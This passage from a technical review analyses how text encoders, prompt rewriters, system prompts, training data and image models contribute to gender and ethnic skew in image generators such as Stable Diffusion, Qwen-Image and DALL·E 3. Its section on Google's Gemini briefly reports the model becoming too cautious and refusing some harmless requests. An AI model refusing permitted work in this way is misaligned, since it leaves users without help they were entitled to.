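If d_f and d_m are the distances to "female nurse" and "male nurse", and ρ is a constant, the formula is

P(woman) = exp(−d_f²/2ρ²) / [ exp(−d_f²/2ρ²) + exp(−d_m²/2ρ²) ]

For example, if d_f² is 1.0, d_m² is 1.2 and 2ρ² is 0.1, the formula predicts that the generator draws women 88% of the time. If the distances are equal, it predicts 50%. The theorem follows almost immediately, but only because the formula assumes the disputed claim. The formula comes from a technique for plotting high-dimensional data, and it has no term for what the image model learned from its training pictures. An image model that had learned to draw 90% of nurses as women, even when the distances were equal, would violate it.

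The third assumption is just as strong, because it means nurses are no more likely than anyone else to be women. *LightFair* justifies it by noting that its own training pictures contain equal numbers of men and women, but the theorem is about the pictures Stable Diffusion draws when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

A second version of the theorem relaxes independence. It lets P(woman | nurse) differ from P(woman) by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and concludes that equal odds then imply

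| d_f² − d_m² | ≤ 2ρ² · ln[ (1 + ε) / (1 − ε) ]

In *LightFair*'s balanced training pictures, ε is below 0.01 and the bound is tight. But if half of the people in a set of pictures are women and 90% of the nurses are, ε is 0.8 and the bound is 2ρ² · ln 9. By the formula in the first assumption, a gap of that size corresponds to odds of nine to one, so the theorem no longer guarantees that equal odds mean nearly equal distances.

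### Why an unbiased vector is not enough

Kuchlous and colleagues have a more careful argument, which they summarize as showing that an unbiased prompt embedding is necessary for balanced pictures. It uses two definitions:

- **Closeness.** The vector for "nurse" is ε-close to "female nurse" if the distance between the two vectors is at most ε.
- **Balance.** Let p be the generator's distribution of pictures for "nurse", and let q be its distribution for "male nurse" or "female nurse". The generator is balanced if TV(p, q) ≤ 1 − v for each gender, where v is the minimum share required for that gender.

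TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. This definition doesn't require anyone to label the pictures, because it uses the generator's own pictures of male and female nurses as the standard.

The proof assumes that pictures of male and female nurses hardly overlap, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is at least 1 − ε. It also assumes a limit, L, on how sharply the image model's output can change when the prompt vector changes. If T is the length of the denoising process and the vector for "nurse" is within ε / (L√T) of the vector for "female nurse", then the TV between the pictures for those two prompts is at most ε. The pictures for "nurse" therefore can't also resemble those for "male nurse", and the TV between them must be at least 1 − 2ε.

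Suppose balance requires at least 30% of each gender, and ε is 0.1. The TV between "nurse" and "male nurse" is then at least 0.8, but balance allows at most 0.7, so the generator isn't balanced.

This rules out only extreme closeness to one gender, which is much narrower than bias in general. Even if "nurse" were twice as far from "male nurse" as from "female nurse", the theorem would apply only if the shorter distance were below the threshold. Kuchlous and colleagues concede that the threshold is extremely strict, and guidance makes it stricter. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the difference between the guided noise estimates for two prompts is 7.5 times the unguided difference, so L is multiplied by 7.5 and the threshold is divided by 7.5.

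Nor would a neutral vector guarantee balance, because the image model could still have a bias of its own.

### A biased encoder with balanced pictures

Kuchlous and colleagues then tested the encoder's effect directly by training a small diffusion model from scratch on gender-balanced pictures. They used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 training pictures of nurses, philosophers and people with no stated occupation, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each category. They represented the text with word2vec vectors, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" (cosine similarity 0.44) than to "man" (0.26). "Philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.29) than to "woman" (0.18), and "person" is about equally close to both.

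After unclear pictures were discarded, two reviewers agreed on a label for each of the rest. Women made up 59.6% of 109 nurses, 44.6% of 130 philosophers and 50.4% of 139 people. If women and men were equally likely to appear, chance could barely explain the figure for nurses but could easily explain the one for philosophers. The 15-point difference between nurses and philosophers is harder to attribute to chance.

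This experiment is the clearest evidence that associations in the text vectors can cause a skew on their own. Training paired each picture of a female nurse with three separate labels: "woman", "nurse" and "person". Because the vectors for "nurse" and "woman" are similar, some of what the model learned to draw for "woman" probably carried over to "nurse". A model that had learned its training data perfectly would still have drawn men as half of its nurses, so the skew depends on imperfect learning, and a small model that produces rough pictures 64 pixels wide may exaggerate it. Even so, the skew was only about 10 points for nurses, far less than auditors find in real generators.

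### Changing only the text vectors

In a finished generator, researchers can modify the text vectors and leave the image model as it is. The classic method, which Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word vectors, removes the gender direction entirely. If g is that direction, with length 1, the new vector is

z′ = z − (z · g) g

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, tried this when using CLIP to classify photographs and found it unreliable, partly because a few prompts give only a rough estimate of g. For image generation they used a gentler method, which shrinks directions instead of removing them:

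z′ = [ I + (λ/n) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ ]⁻¹ z

The sum runs over n pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The more a direction separates the two prompts in each pair, the more the matrix shrinks it, and λ sets the strength of the shrinking. The matrix was fitted to 80 professions and applied to 20 others in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The same method works on bias unrelated to people. Given the prompt "a photo of a waterbird", Stable Diffusion drew only birds with water behind them. Chuang and colleagues built a matrix from pairs of prompts that placed other animals against water and land, and the generator then drew waterbirds on land too.

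Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, added a small linear network after the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained it to minimize

L = L_text + λ L_fair

The loss term L_text penalizes any change to the vectors, and L_fair penalizes unequal distances, such as "doctor" being closer to "male doctor" than to "female doctor". *LightFair* fine-tunes the encoder itself so that each occupation's vector is equally far from the average picture of a man and the average picture of a woman.

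Each study reports skew on a different scale, with equal shares as the reference. The last column of this table converts the gender scores into the average share of whichever gender was more common:

| Method | Generator | Published score | Share of the more common gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, CLIP labels | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.412 → 0.354 | 79% → 75% |
| Chuang and colleagues, human labels | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.472 → 0.372 | 83% → 76% |
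| Fair Mapping | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.447 → 0.363 | 95% → 86% |
| *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 → 0.30 | 87% → 65% |
| *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 → 0.33 | 93% → 67% |

The conversion of Fair Mapping's scores into gender shares is doubtful. The paper reports a race score of 0.465 for the unmodified generator, but its published formula can't give more than 0.433 with four racial groups. If Li and colleagues left out one of the formula's divisions, the gender shares would be 82% and 76%. They report a larger improvement on race, from 0.465 to 0.211.

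Chuang and colleagues' matrix had a large effect on the vectors but a small one on the pictures. For the unseen professions, it cut the average distance between the male and female prompts from 0.54 to 0.16, while the more common gender's share of the pictures fell by about four percentage points. That drop would be weak evidence on its own because scores varied so much between professions (the standard deviation was about 0.25), but the human labels show a larger drop.

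One possible reason for the small effect is that gender can still be recovered from the rest of the vector. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) cites Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 criticism that bias remains in the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" may still be close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer" after the gender direction is removed. Another possible reason is that the image model has its own bias.

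Other groups got very different results with the same matrix. *LightFair* reports that it cut the more common gender's share from 93% to 72% in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but also lowered the pictures' visual appeal score from 5.12 to 3.53. Li and colleagues found no improvement in gender skew in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the skew score went from 0.447 to 0.457.

Fair Mapping's results also show why any such change needs careful interpretation. When Li and colleagues trained their network with L_text alone, which doesn't reward fairness, the gender score still fell from 0.447 to 0.403, about half of the full method's improvement. Slightly distorting the vectors may weaken a stereotype just because the image model no longer receives exactly the vectors it was trained on. A good test of the encoder's bias should therefore include a control that changes the vectors by the same amount in an unrelated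 direction.

*LightFair* has the largest effect. Its training only evens out distances and never uses the gender shares in the pictures for "nurse" or "CEO", so the fall in skew is evidence that those distances matter. However, the main tests cover just six occupations. On 30 more varied prompts about the same occupations, such as "A taxi driver from Crimea", the score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48.

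The method uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising process and the retrained one for the rest. This still reduces the skew, so the first quarter doesn't irreversibly determine a person's gender in these generators. Switching encoders much later had almost no effect.

None of this establishes that the encoder caused the original skew. Adding "male" to a prompt also changes the nurses' gender, but that doesn't mean the missing word caused the bias. *LightFair* used the text vectors in a similar way, adjusting the distances to aim for particular mixes of doctors, and could move Stable Diffusion from 90% men towards 70% women. A retrained encoder might therefore produce balanced pictures by offsetting a bias in the image model.

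### Rebuilding a concept from other words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, worked backwards from pictures to words. Their method, Conceptor, takes 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion drew for a concept such as "a painter" and looks for a weighted sum of token embeddings that makes the generator draw similar ones:

w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₅₀w₅₀

Conceptor learns both the words and their weights from the pictures. A small network assigns a weight of zero or more to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary. Training adjusts this network so that Stable Diffusion can remove noise from the 100 pictures when its prompt contains w*, the weighted sum of the token embeddings. Conceptor keeps the 50 tokens with the largest weights. The text encoder then processes the sum like any other token embedding.

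The sum for "painter" included "Monet", "Picasso" and "Impressionism". When Chefer and colleagues removed "Monet" from the sum behind one picture, the painting disappeared from it. In a picture of a professor, the weight on "nerdy" affected the man's baldness, glasses and suit, and the library behind him. In one picture of a president, reducing the weight on "Trump" made the face look more like Obama's.

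Conceptor is a good way to find associations that nobody thought to test, but it can't show whether they come from the text encoder or the image model. It searches for a sum of token vectors that reproduces the pictures, and both components shape the pictures. If the image model alone had learned to draw professors as bald, adding a token associated with baldness would still improve the match, even if CLIP's vector for "professor" encoded nothing about hair.

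### CLIP as both encoder and judge

Several of these studies use CLIP both to represent the prompts and to label the pictures. If CLIP associates nurses with women, that stereotype can affect both its vector for "nurse" and its labels for ambiguous figures. Occupations with stronger gender associations in CLIP would then show a larger measured skew, even if those associations had no effect on what the generator drew. This could explain the correlation Kuchlous and colleagues found, because they sorted the pictures with CLIP.

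The tests that change the vectors are less vulnerable. If CLIP makes the same mistakes before and after the change, they can't create a large difference between the two. There is also evidence that doesn't rely on CLIP's labels:

- Human annotators found a larger drop in skew than CLIP did in Chuang and colleagues' pictures.
- *LightFair* labels gender and race with separate classifiers.
- Kuchlous and colleagues' model trained from scratch used word2vec vectors and human labels.

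Changing the vectors could still affect the gender labels by making people look more androgynous. *LightFair* checked this for pictures of doctors. Its classifier was close to undecided on 6 of 100 pictures from the original generator and 5 of 100 from the modified one.

CLIP's biases also distort evaluations of image generators, because researchers often score how well a picture matches its prompt by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. When Kuchlous and colleagues scored a set of pictures of medical professionals this way, pictures of men scored 0.02 higher than pictures of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that draws only female nurses would therefore seem to follow its prompts better than a balanced one. Kuchlous and colleagues suggest scoring each picture against both "male nurse" and "female nurse" and keeping the higher score.

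When Fair Mapping was used to debias images by gender, the CLIP score for occupations fell from 0.232 to 0.202. Part of that drop may be because CLIP gives lower scores to less stereotypical pictures. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because people's ratings of how well the pictures matched their prompts also fell, from 3.68 to 3.08.

### Do the results apply to newer generators?

Nearly all of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1, which both date from 2022 and combine CLIP with a U-Net. Many newer generators use a different kind of text encoder and a transformer in place of the U-Net.

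Gender bias could arguably get through in newer image models too, because they also receive the prompt as vectors, and even contextless embeddings should keep an occupation's usual gender association. This argument doesn't establish whether the bias does get through, or how much.

*LightFair* includes one small test on a version of Stable Diffusion with a transformer as its image model. Retraining the encoder reduced the gender score from an already low 0.33 to 0.29, which is equivalent to the share of the more common gender falling from about 67% to 65%. *LightFair* reports this as a success, but the drop is smaller than the variation of 0.05 to 0.10 between repeated evaluations in its main experiments. The small effect could mean that this image model depends less on the encoder's associations, or that there was less skew to remove.

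## What changes when a language model interprets or rewrites the prompt?

CLIP's text encoder and T5's encoder can only turn a prompt into vectors. The general-purpose language models in many newer generators can also follow instructions and write text. This gives developers two more ways to influence a picture before the image model starts drawing.

Some image generators use a language model as the text encoder and place a hidden system prompt before the user's words. Qwen-Image's system prompt starts "Describe the image by detailing the color, shape, size, texture". The language model processes this instruction and the user's prompt together, and the image model receives the resulting vectors. These language models process text from left to right, so the vector for a word in the user's prompt, such as "nurse", can include information from the instruction before it. The language model doesn't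 write any text, so there is no rewritten prompt to inspect.

The other method is to have a language model rewrite the prompt before a text encoder processes it. "A nurse" might become "a young woman in blue scrubs on a hospital ward". The new prompt is ordinary text, so anyone who can obtain it can check whether it states a gender. FLUX.2 supports both methods.

### Comparing eight generators

*Aligned but Stereotypical?*, which its researchers posted in December 2025 and later revised, tests both methods. It describes 256 occupations in four ways, for a total of 1,024 prompts:

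1. The occupation alone, such as "a botanist".
2. The occupation with one demographic attribute, such as "an Asian botanist".
3. The same with an activity, such as "an Asian botanist is listening to music".
4. A long description that a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote from the occupation alone.

The researchers generated ten pictures per prompt with each of eight generators, four of which use a language model as their text encoder. Another model labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the pictures. The skew score is 0 if all categories are equally common and 1 if every picture falls into the same one. It leaves out any attribute the prompt states, so gender isn't scored for "a male botanist".

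On average, the generators with language-model encoders had more skew and matched their prompts better. The researchers repeated the scoring for six generators with two other judges, InternVL3 and GPT-4o. All but the last column come from InternVL3:

| Generator | Text encoder | Occupation | With attribute | With activity | Long description | Average | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
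| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.841 | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | CLIP and T5 | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
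| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.867 | 0.897 |

The gap between the two groups is only about 0.04 with InternVL3's labels, and FLUX.1 Kontext is more skewed than SANA with GPT-4o's labels. The order also depends on the age categories. With people sorted into young, middle-aged and older adults, SANA scored 0.685, slightly below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.699) and FLUX.1-dev (0.688). Only Qwen-Image still stood out, at 0.728.

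The scores look alarming partly because of how the scale works. The study uses three gender categories. If it uses the usual score, which divides the straight-line distance from equal shares by the largest possible distance, a generator that drew half men and half women would score 0.5. With only ten pictures per prompt, even a generator equally likely to draw each category would score about 0.3 by chance.

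The better prompt matching may also be partly an artefact of measuring it with CLIP, as the study did. CLIP can give higher scores to stereotypical pictures, as Kuchlous and colleagues found for doctors and nurses, so a generator with more skew could get a slightly better score for that reason alone.

### What rewriting adds

All six generators had more skew with the long descriptions than with the occupation alone. Each generator is compared with itself, so differences between generators can't explain the increase. The paper gives higher figures elsewhere for SANA (0.890) and Qwen-Image (0.908).

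When a language model rewrites a prompt, it can add details such as gender and age that the prompt didn't specify. Qwen2.5-7B turned "a home health aide" into a woman in her late 40s and "an agricultural scientist" into a middle-aged man with a neat beard. It didn't state the accountant's gender but described a suit and tie, which will probably have much the same effect on the image as writing "man".

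However, the study used one description per occupation for all ten pictures. Suppose a rewriter chose the accountant's gender at random for each request. Users would get about as many men as women overall, but this test would show ten men or ten women. A fair test of a rewriter would use a new rewrite for each picture.

### The female civil engineer

Naming one attribute can increase skew in the others. When asked for "a female civil engineer", the generators often drew white women with blonde hair. Adding an attribute raised the ethnicity score, based on InternVL3's labels, from 0.773 to 0.881 in SANA and from 0.725 to 0.828 in Qwen-Image. The age score fell by about 0.04 in both, so skew doesn't increase in every attribute.

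This probably happens because the extra word narrows the range of training pictures that fit the prompt. If 60% of the civil engineers in those pictures were white, but 80% of the female ones were, adding "female" would raise the white share to 80%. This effect doesn't require a language model, and the overall score also rose in both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. A rewriter that adds only a gender could therefore balance men and women while making the pictures less ethnically diverse.

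### Removing the system prompt

The two groups of generators also differ in size, training pictures and image model, any of which could explain the gap. A better test of the system prompt is to remove it and change nothing else in the generator.

The researchers first measured the effect on the text vectors. For each occupation o, they calculated

B(o) = cos(g_m, o) − cos(g_f, o)

where g_m and g_f are the average vectors for male words and female words. Removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations. The average cosines with male and female words were 0.712 and 0.682 with the system prompt, and 0.705 and 0.692 without it. The gap therefore fell from 0.030 to 0.013.

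The pictures hardly changed. Averaged over all four attributes, the skew score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA. SANA's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916, but on TIBET, another set of prompts, gender scores fell by about 0.03 in both generators. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The researchers say that system prompts carry bias into the pictures. Their results are consistent with a small effect, but nearly all the skew remained when they removed the system prompt. That skew must come from the language model's own associations, the image model or the data behind them. The small difference that removing the prompt made is also hard to interpret, because the image models were presumably trained on vectors computed with the system prompt.

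The study's other evidence comes from letting the language model continue writing after the system prompt and the user's prompt. The resulting text often mentioned a gender, and its demographic attributes agreed with those in the pictures 64% of the time. Chance might produce nearly as much agreement. If 76% of the texts and 76% of the pictures showed men, and the two were unrelated, they would agree on gender about 64% of the time. The text is also only a way of probing what the vectors might contain, since the image model never receives it.

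### FairPro

The proposed remedy, FairPro, creates a new system prompt for every request. It has the generator's own language model identify stereotypes the user's prompt might invite, then write an instruction that avoids them. The generator encodes the user's original words together with this instruction. For "a female data engineer", the instruction should keep the gender and vary the age, ethnicity and appearance.

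The table compares FairPro with alternatives on the occupation-only prompts. Lower skew is better, and so is a higher match with the prompt:

| Method | Qwen-Image skew | Qwen-Image match | SANA skew | SANA match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.277 | 0.857 | 0.275 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.272 | 0.847 | 0.269 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.277 | 0.872 | 0.275 |
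| FairPro without the user's prompt | 0.849 | 0.277 | 0.842 | 0.273 |
| FairPro without step-by-step reasoning | 0.823 | 0.273 | 0.816 | 0.269 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.277 | 0.746 | 0.262 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.293 | 0.862 | 0.308 |

The fixed fairness instruction made the skew slightly worse, so replacing a familiar system prompt with an unfamiliar one doesn't reduce skew by itself. Rewriting the user's prompt also did little to reduce the skew, perhaps because the rewrites were vague. For example, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which still doesn't specify a gender.

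Across all four kinds of prompt, FairPro lowered the gender score from 0.925 to 0.816 in Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 in SANA, so most of the gender skew remained. If the score uses the usual formula and the third gender category is almost never used, the more common gender's share fell from roughly 95% to 87% in Qwen-Image and from roughly 94% to 84% in SANA.

The drawbacks were small. On GenEval's own scoring, Qwen-Image's score fell by 0.003 and SANA's by 0.001. SANA's images matched their prompts somewhat less well as measured by CLIP, and they took 23% longer to generate, compared with 5% longer for Qwen-Image.

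FairPro shows that an instruction to the text encoder can change who appears in a picture, but not that the default instruction caused the original skew.

### Does a different setting help?

Rewriters mostly add settings, activities and visual detail. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested whether such additions weaken stereotypes. They wrote 1,656 prompts for 92 roles. Each prompt gave no particular setting, a setting related to the job, or one unrelated to it. They generated 66,240 images with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, and used GPT-5-mini to label 30 attributes.

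Nurses were women in 99% of the pictures from every generator, and the share varied by at most five percentage points between settings. Mechanics were men in 94% to 100% of the pictures. Qwen-Image is the only one of the four generators that uses a general language model as its encoder, but SDXL already drew nurses as women 99% of the time, so Qwen-Image's share could hardly have been higher.

Kolli and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate persistent associations, so they don't show how common such associations are. For a broader measure, the study uses

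BI = 1 − H(p) / log K

where H(p) is the entropy of an attribute's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and K is the number of possible labels. BI is 0 if all the labels are equally common and 1 if there is only one. When the researchers pooled all the roles, the average BI rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When they calculated it for each role separately, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

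The pooled BI can rise while the average BI per role falls. Suppose 90% of nurses are women and 90% of mechanics are men. Pooled together, the two roles are balanced, so the BI is 0, but for each role it is 0.53. If an unrelated setting lowers the men's share among mechanics to 70%, the pooled BI rises to 0.03 while the average per role falls to 0.32. Unrelated settings slightly weaken the typical look of a role on average, and leave some gender associations almost unchanged, even though they raise the pooled BI.

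In the same study, 93% of the associations between roles and labels stayed the same when the wording changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average label appeared in only about 1% of the pictures. The test would miss most real changes in labels that rare.

A person's job could have influenced GPT-5-mini's labels, but three human annotators largely agreed with them on a sample of 1,200 pictures. Adding a park or a shopping trip to the prompt therefore seems unlikely to produce many male nurses unless the rewriter also specifies that the nurses are male.

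### When the language model also draws

In a unified multimodal model, the same network processes text and generates pictures. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a type in which an encoder turns training pictures into sequences of image tokens. The language model learns to predict these tokens one at a time, as it does with words, and a decoder turns its predictions into a picture.

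They tested six such models on 50 occupations, with 160 pictures of each. The gender score they used is the difference between men's and women's shares of the pictures. It ranged from 0.83 to 0.90 for the six models and was 0.67 for Stable Diffusion, so the more common gender made up about 92% to 95% of the six models' pictures and about 84% of Stable Diffusion's. As with the eight generators, the models differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison what caused the gap.

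To find where the skew arises, the researchers examined one model, VILA-U. A simple classifier could recover gender from the vectors its image encoder produced for a balanced set of face photographs, and VILA-U drew the right group when a prompt named one. The researchers inferred that the encoder and decoder preserve gender accurately. They then compared the image tokens for neutral prompts with those for prompts that named a group. The tokens for a neutral prompt were most like those for the group VILA-U usually drew.

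Liu and colleagues conclude that the skew comes mainly from the language model. This is almost certain in this design, because the language model chooses all the image tokens and the decoder only converts them to pixels. If most of the pictures for "firefighter" are of men, their tokens will resemble those for "male firefighter". The result doesn't show whether the language model learned the association from text or from pictures, since it trained on both.

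Their other experiments are more informative. They showed the models a blank image and asked about the gender of people in various occupations. Janus often declined to name a gender, but its pictures were heavily skewed. Training VILA-U to recognize people's gender and race in pictures barely reduced its gender score, from 0.89 to 0.83. Training it to draw balanced pictures reduced the score to 0.27, and adding a penalty for favouring one gender reduced it to 0.25. So even when the same network answers questions and draws pictures, its neutral answers about nurses are poor evidence that its pictures of nurses will be balanced.

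Some commercial generators may work similarly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as built into the language model's architecture.

### Corrections by developers

Developers have long used the text side of image generators to make their pictures more diverse. OpenAI added a correction to DALL·E 2 for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the correction.

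For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. The Decoder, a technology news site, published what it identified as the instruction. It told ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender directly, and added that "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or race".

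OpenAI scored several versions on how well they produced the behaviour it wanted. Tuning the instruction raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewrite by another language model raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

The system card also describes side effects. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to things that weren't human. Specifying one person's ethnicity could also affect how another person looked, which is semantic leakage, so even a carefully rewritten prompt doesn't fully control who appears. When the prompt described an Asian guitarist beside a woman playing the violin, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but "African" didn't have the same effect.

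Google's correction failed more publicly, and in February 2024 the company suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the company's explanation. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when asked for football players, for example, but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

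A mix of ethnicities may be a reasonable default for football players, but not for people in a particular historical setting. Applying the same correction to both can therefore create a new skew. Raghavan doesn't say whether Google made the correction by rewriting prompts, changing a system prompt or training the image model further, so we can't tell from this case which of these methods is most likely to fail.

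### What developers disclose

Developers now disclose more about whether they rewrite prompts than about how. Microsoft states that customers can't turn off rewriting for DALL·E 3 on its Azure service, but they receive the revised prompt. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says that rewriting is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4 and that customers can turn it off. Google returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words.

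According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, a language model automatically revises the prompt when it calls the image generation tool. The tool returns the revised prompt with the picture, so an outside auditor can count how often "a nurse" becomes "a female nurse" without access to the image model. But the documentation doesn't include the instructions that guide the revision.

OpenAI's recent safety reports don't fill that gap. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that can reason and search the web to turn a basic prompt into a finished picture, which gives the language model many more chances to add details. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, gives test results for categories such as sexual, violent and political content, but none for demographic skew, and it doesn't describe how the system rewrites prompts.

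## What do the training data, the image model and guidance add?

A text encoder that associates nurses with women may cause only part of the skew in generated pictures of nurses. The training pictures of nurses may also show mostly women, the image model may exaggerate that imbalance, and guidance may increase it further. Stable Diffusion is the easiest generator to compare with its training data because that data came from LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web.

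### Counting the people in LAION

The LAION-400M dataset has about 400 million captioned pictures but no record of who is in them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added that information in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used a program to draw boxes around people and discarded any box with a side under 30 pixels, which left 200 million people in 108 million pictures.

Three vision-language models first sorted three million boxes by gender into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". A smaller classifier, trained on 100,000 boxes on which the models mostly agreed, then labelled the whole dataset. It labelled 42% of the boxes as men and 35% as women.

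The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, but these were boxes that were easy for the three models. On two existing datasets, its accuracy was 95% and 90%. Two people also checked 648 pictures and never called someone a man whom the classifier had called a woman, or the reverse. They disagreed with it only about "unclear" and "mixed" cases, partly because it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. The gender labels therefore seem good enough for comparing large groups of pictures. The race labels are less reliable, since the two people often disagreed with each other about them.

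### How well do the data predict the bias?

Girrbach and colleagues then took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they found the captions that contain it, kept the pictures that show only men or only women, and calculated the women's share, t. They also had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 draw "A picture of a sailor" and so on, aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, and calculated the women's share again, g. Finally, they fitted a straight line:

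ĝ = a + b · t

The usual measure of how well a line fits is

R² = 1 − Σ (g − ĝ)² / Σ (g − ḡ)²

where ĝ is the line's prediction for a word and ḡ is the average of g over all the words. R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for 1.4.

They did the same for versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, measuring a word's gender association by whether its vector was closer to pictures of women or of men. For one version, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which pictures they used, and was highest with pictures from LAION itself. A second word list, with more adjectives and general concepts, gave lower correlations.

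Girrbach and colleagues summarize this by saying that direct co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of the gender bias. That figure is R², which measures how much of the variation between words the line accounts for, not how much of the skew the data caused. Suppose three occupations are 40%, 50% and 60% women in the training pictures, and 30%, 50% and 70% in the generated ones. R² would be 1, even though the generator had doubled the gaps between occupations.

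A good prediction also doesn't show what caused the bias. Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder was trained on a different set of web pictures, which probably contains many of the same stereotypes, so some of the correlation with LAION could come from the encoder. The versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M used no other data, but they could have learned some associations indirectly. They might associate "midwife" with women partly because captions about midwives share words with captions about nurses.

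A smaller problem is that one of the three models used to produce the LAION labels also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures. Any mistakes common to both sets of labels would artificially improve the fit.

The unexplained 30–40% is just as hard to interpret. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points. The rest could come from indirect associations, measurement error and real changes made by the model. To establish cause, researchers would have to train the same model twice, on data with different shares of women, and compare the results.

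### The amplification paradox

If a generator simply learned its data, it should reproduce the skew in the data without adding to it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this with 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with training pictures whose captions mention the same occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

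A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 10% of the engineers mentioned earlier in the generated pictures and 25% in the training set, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average A for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

But about 60% of the captions stated a gender, while none of the prompts did. People seem more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

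For example, a training set might contain 800 pictures of male mechanics and 200 of female mechanics. If removing the pictures whose captions state a gender leaves 560 men and 64 women, the women's share falls from 20% to about 10%. A generator that perfectly learned which pictures go with the bare word "mechanic" would then draw women about 10% of the time. It would seem to have halved their share compared with the full training set.

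This happened with the engineers. Among those whose captions didn't state a gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures, so the 15-point gap disappears in this comparison.

Captions and prompts also differed in other ways. Many captions with the word "president" were about presidents of companies or associations, while Stable Diffusion mostly drew heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions per occupation whose sentence embeddings were most similar to the prompt's. The table shows the amplification in percentage points:

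| Training captions used for comparison | Average of four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Most similar, without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

The figures in the last two rows may be too low. If the sentence encoder places "a photo of a nurse" closer to captions of female nurses, the training pictures it selects will be more skewed, and the generator will seem to amplify the skew less. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder could have such biases. They chose one other than CLIP so that it wouldn't share the biases of Stable Diffusion's encoder.

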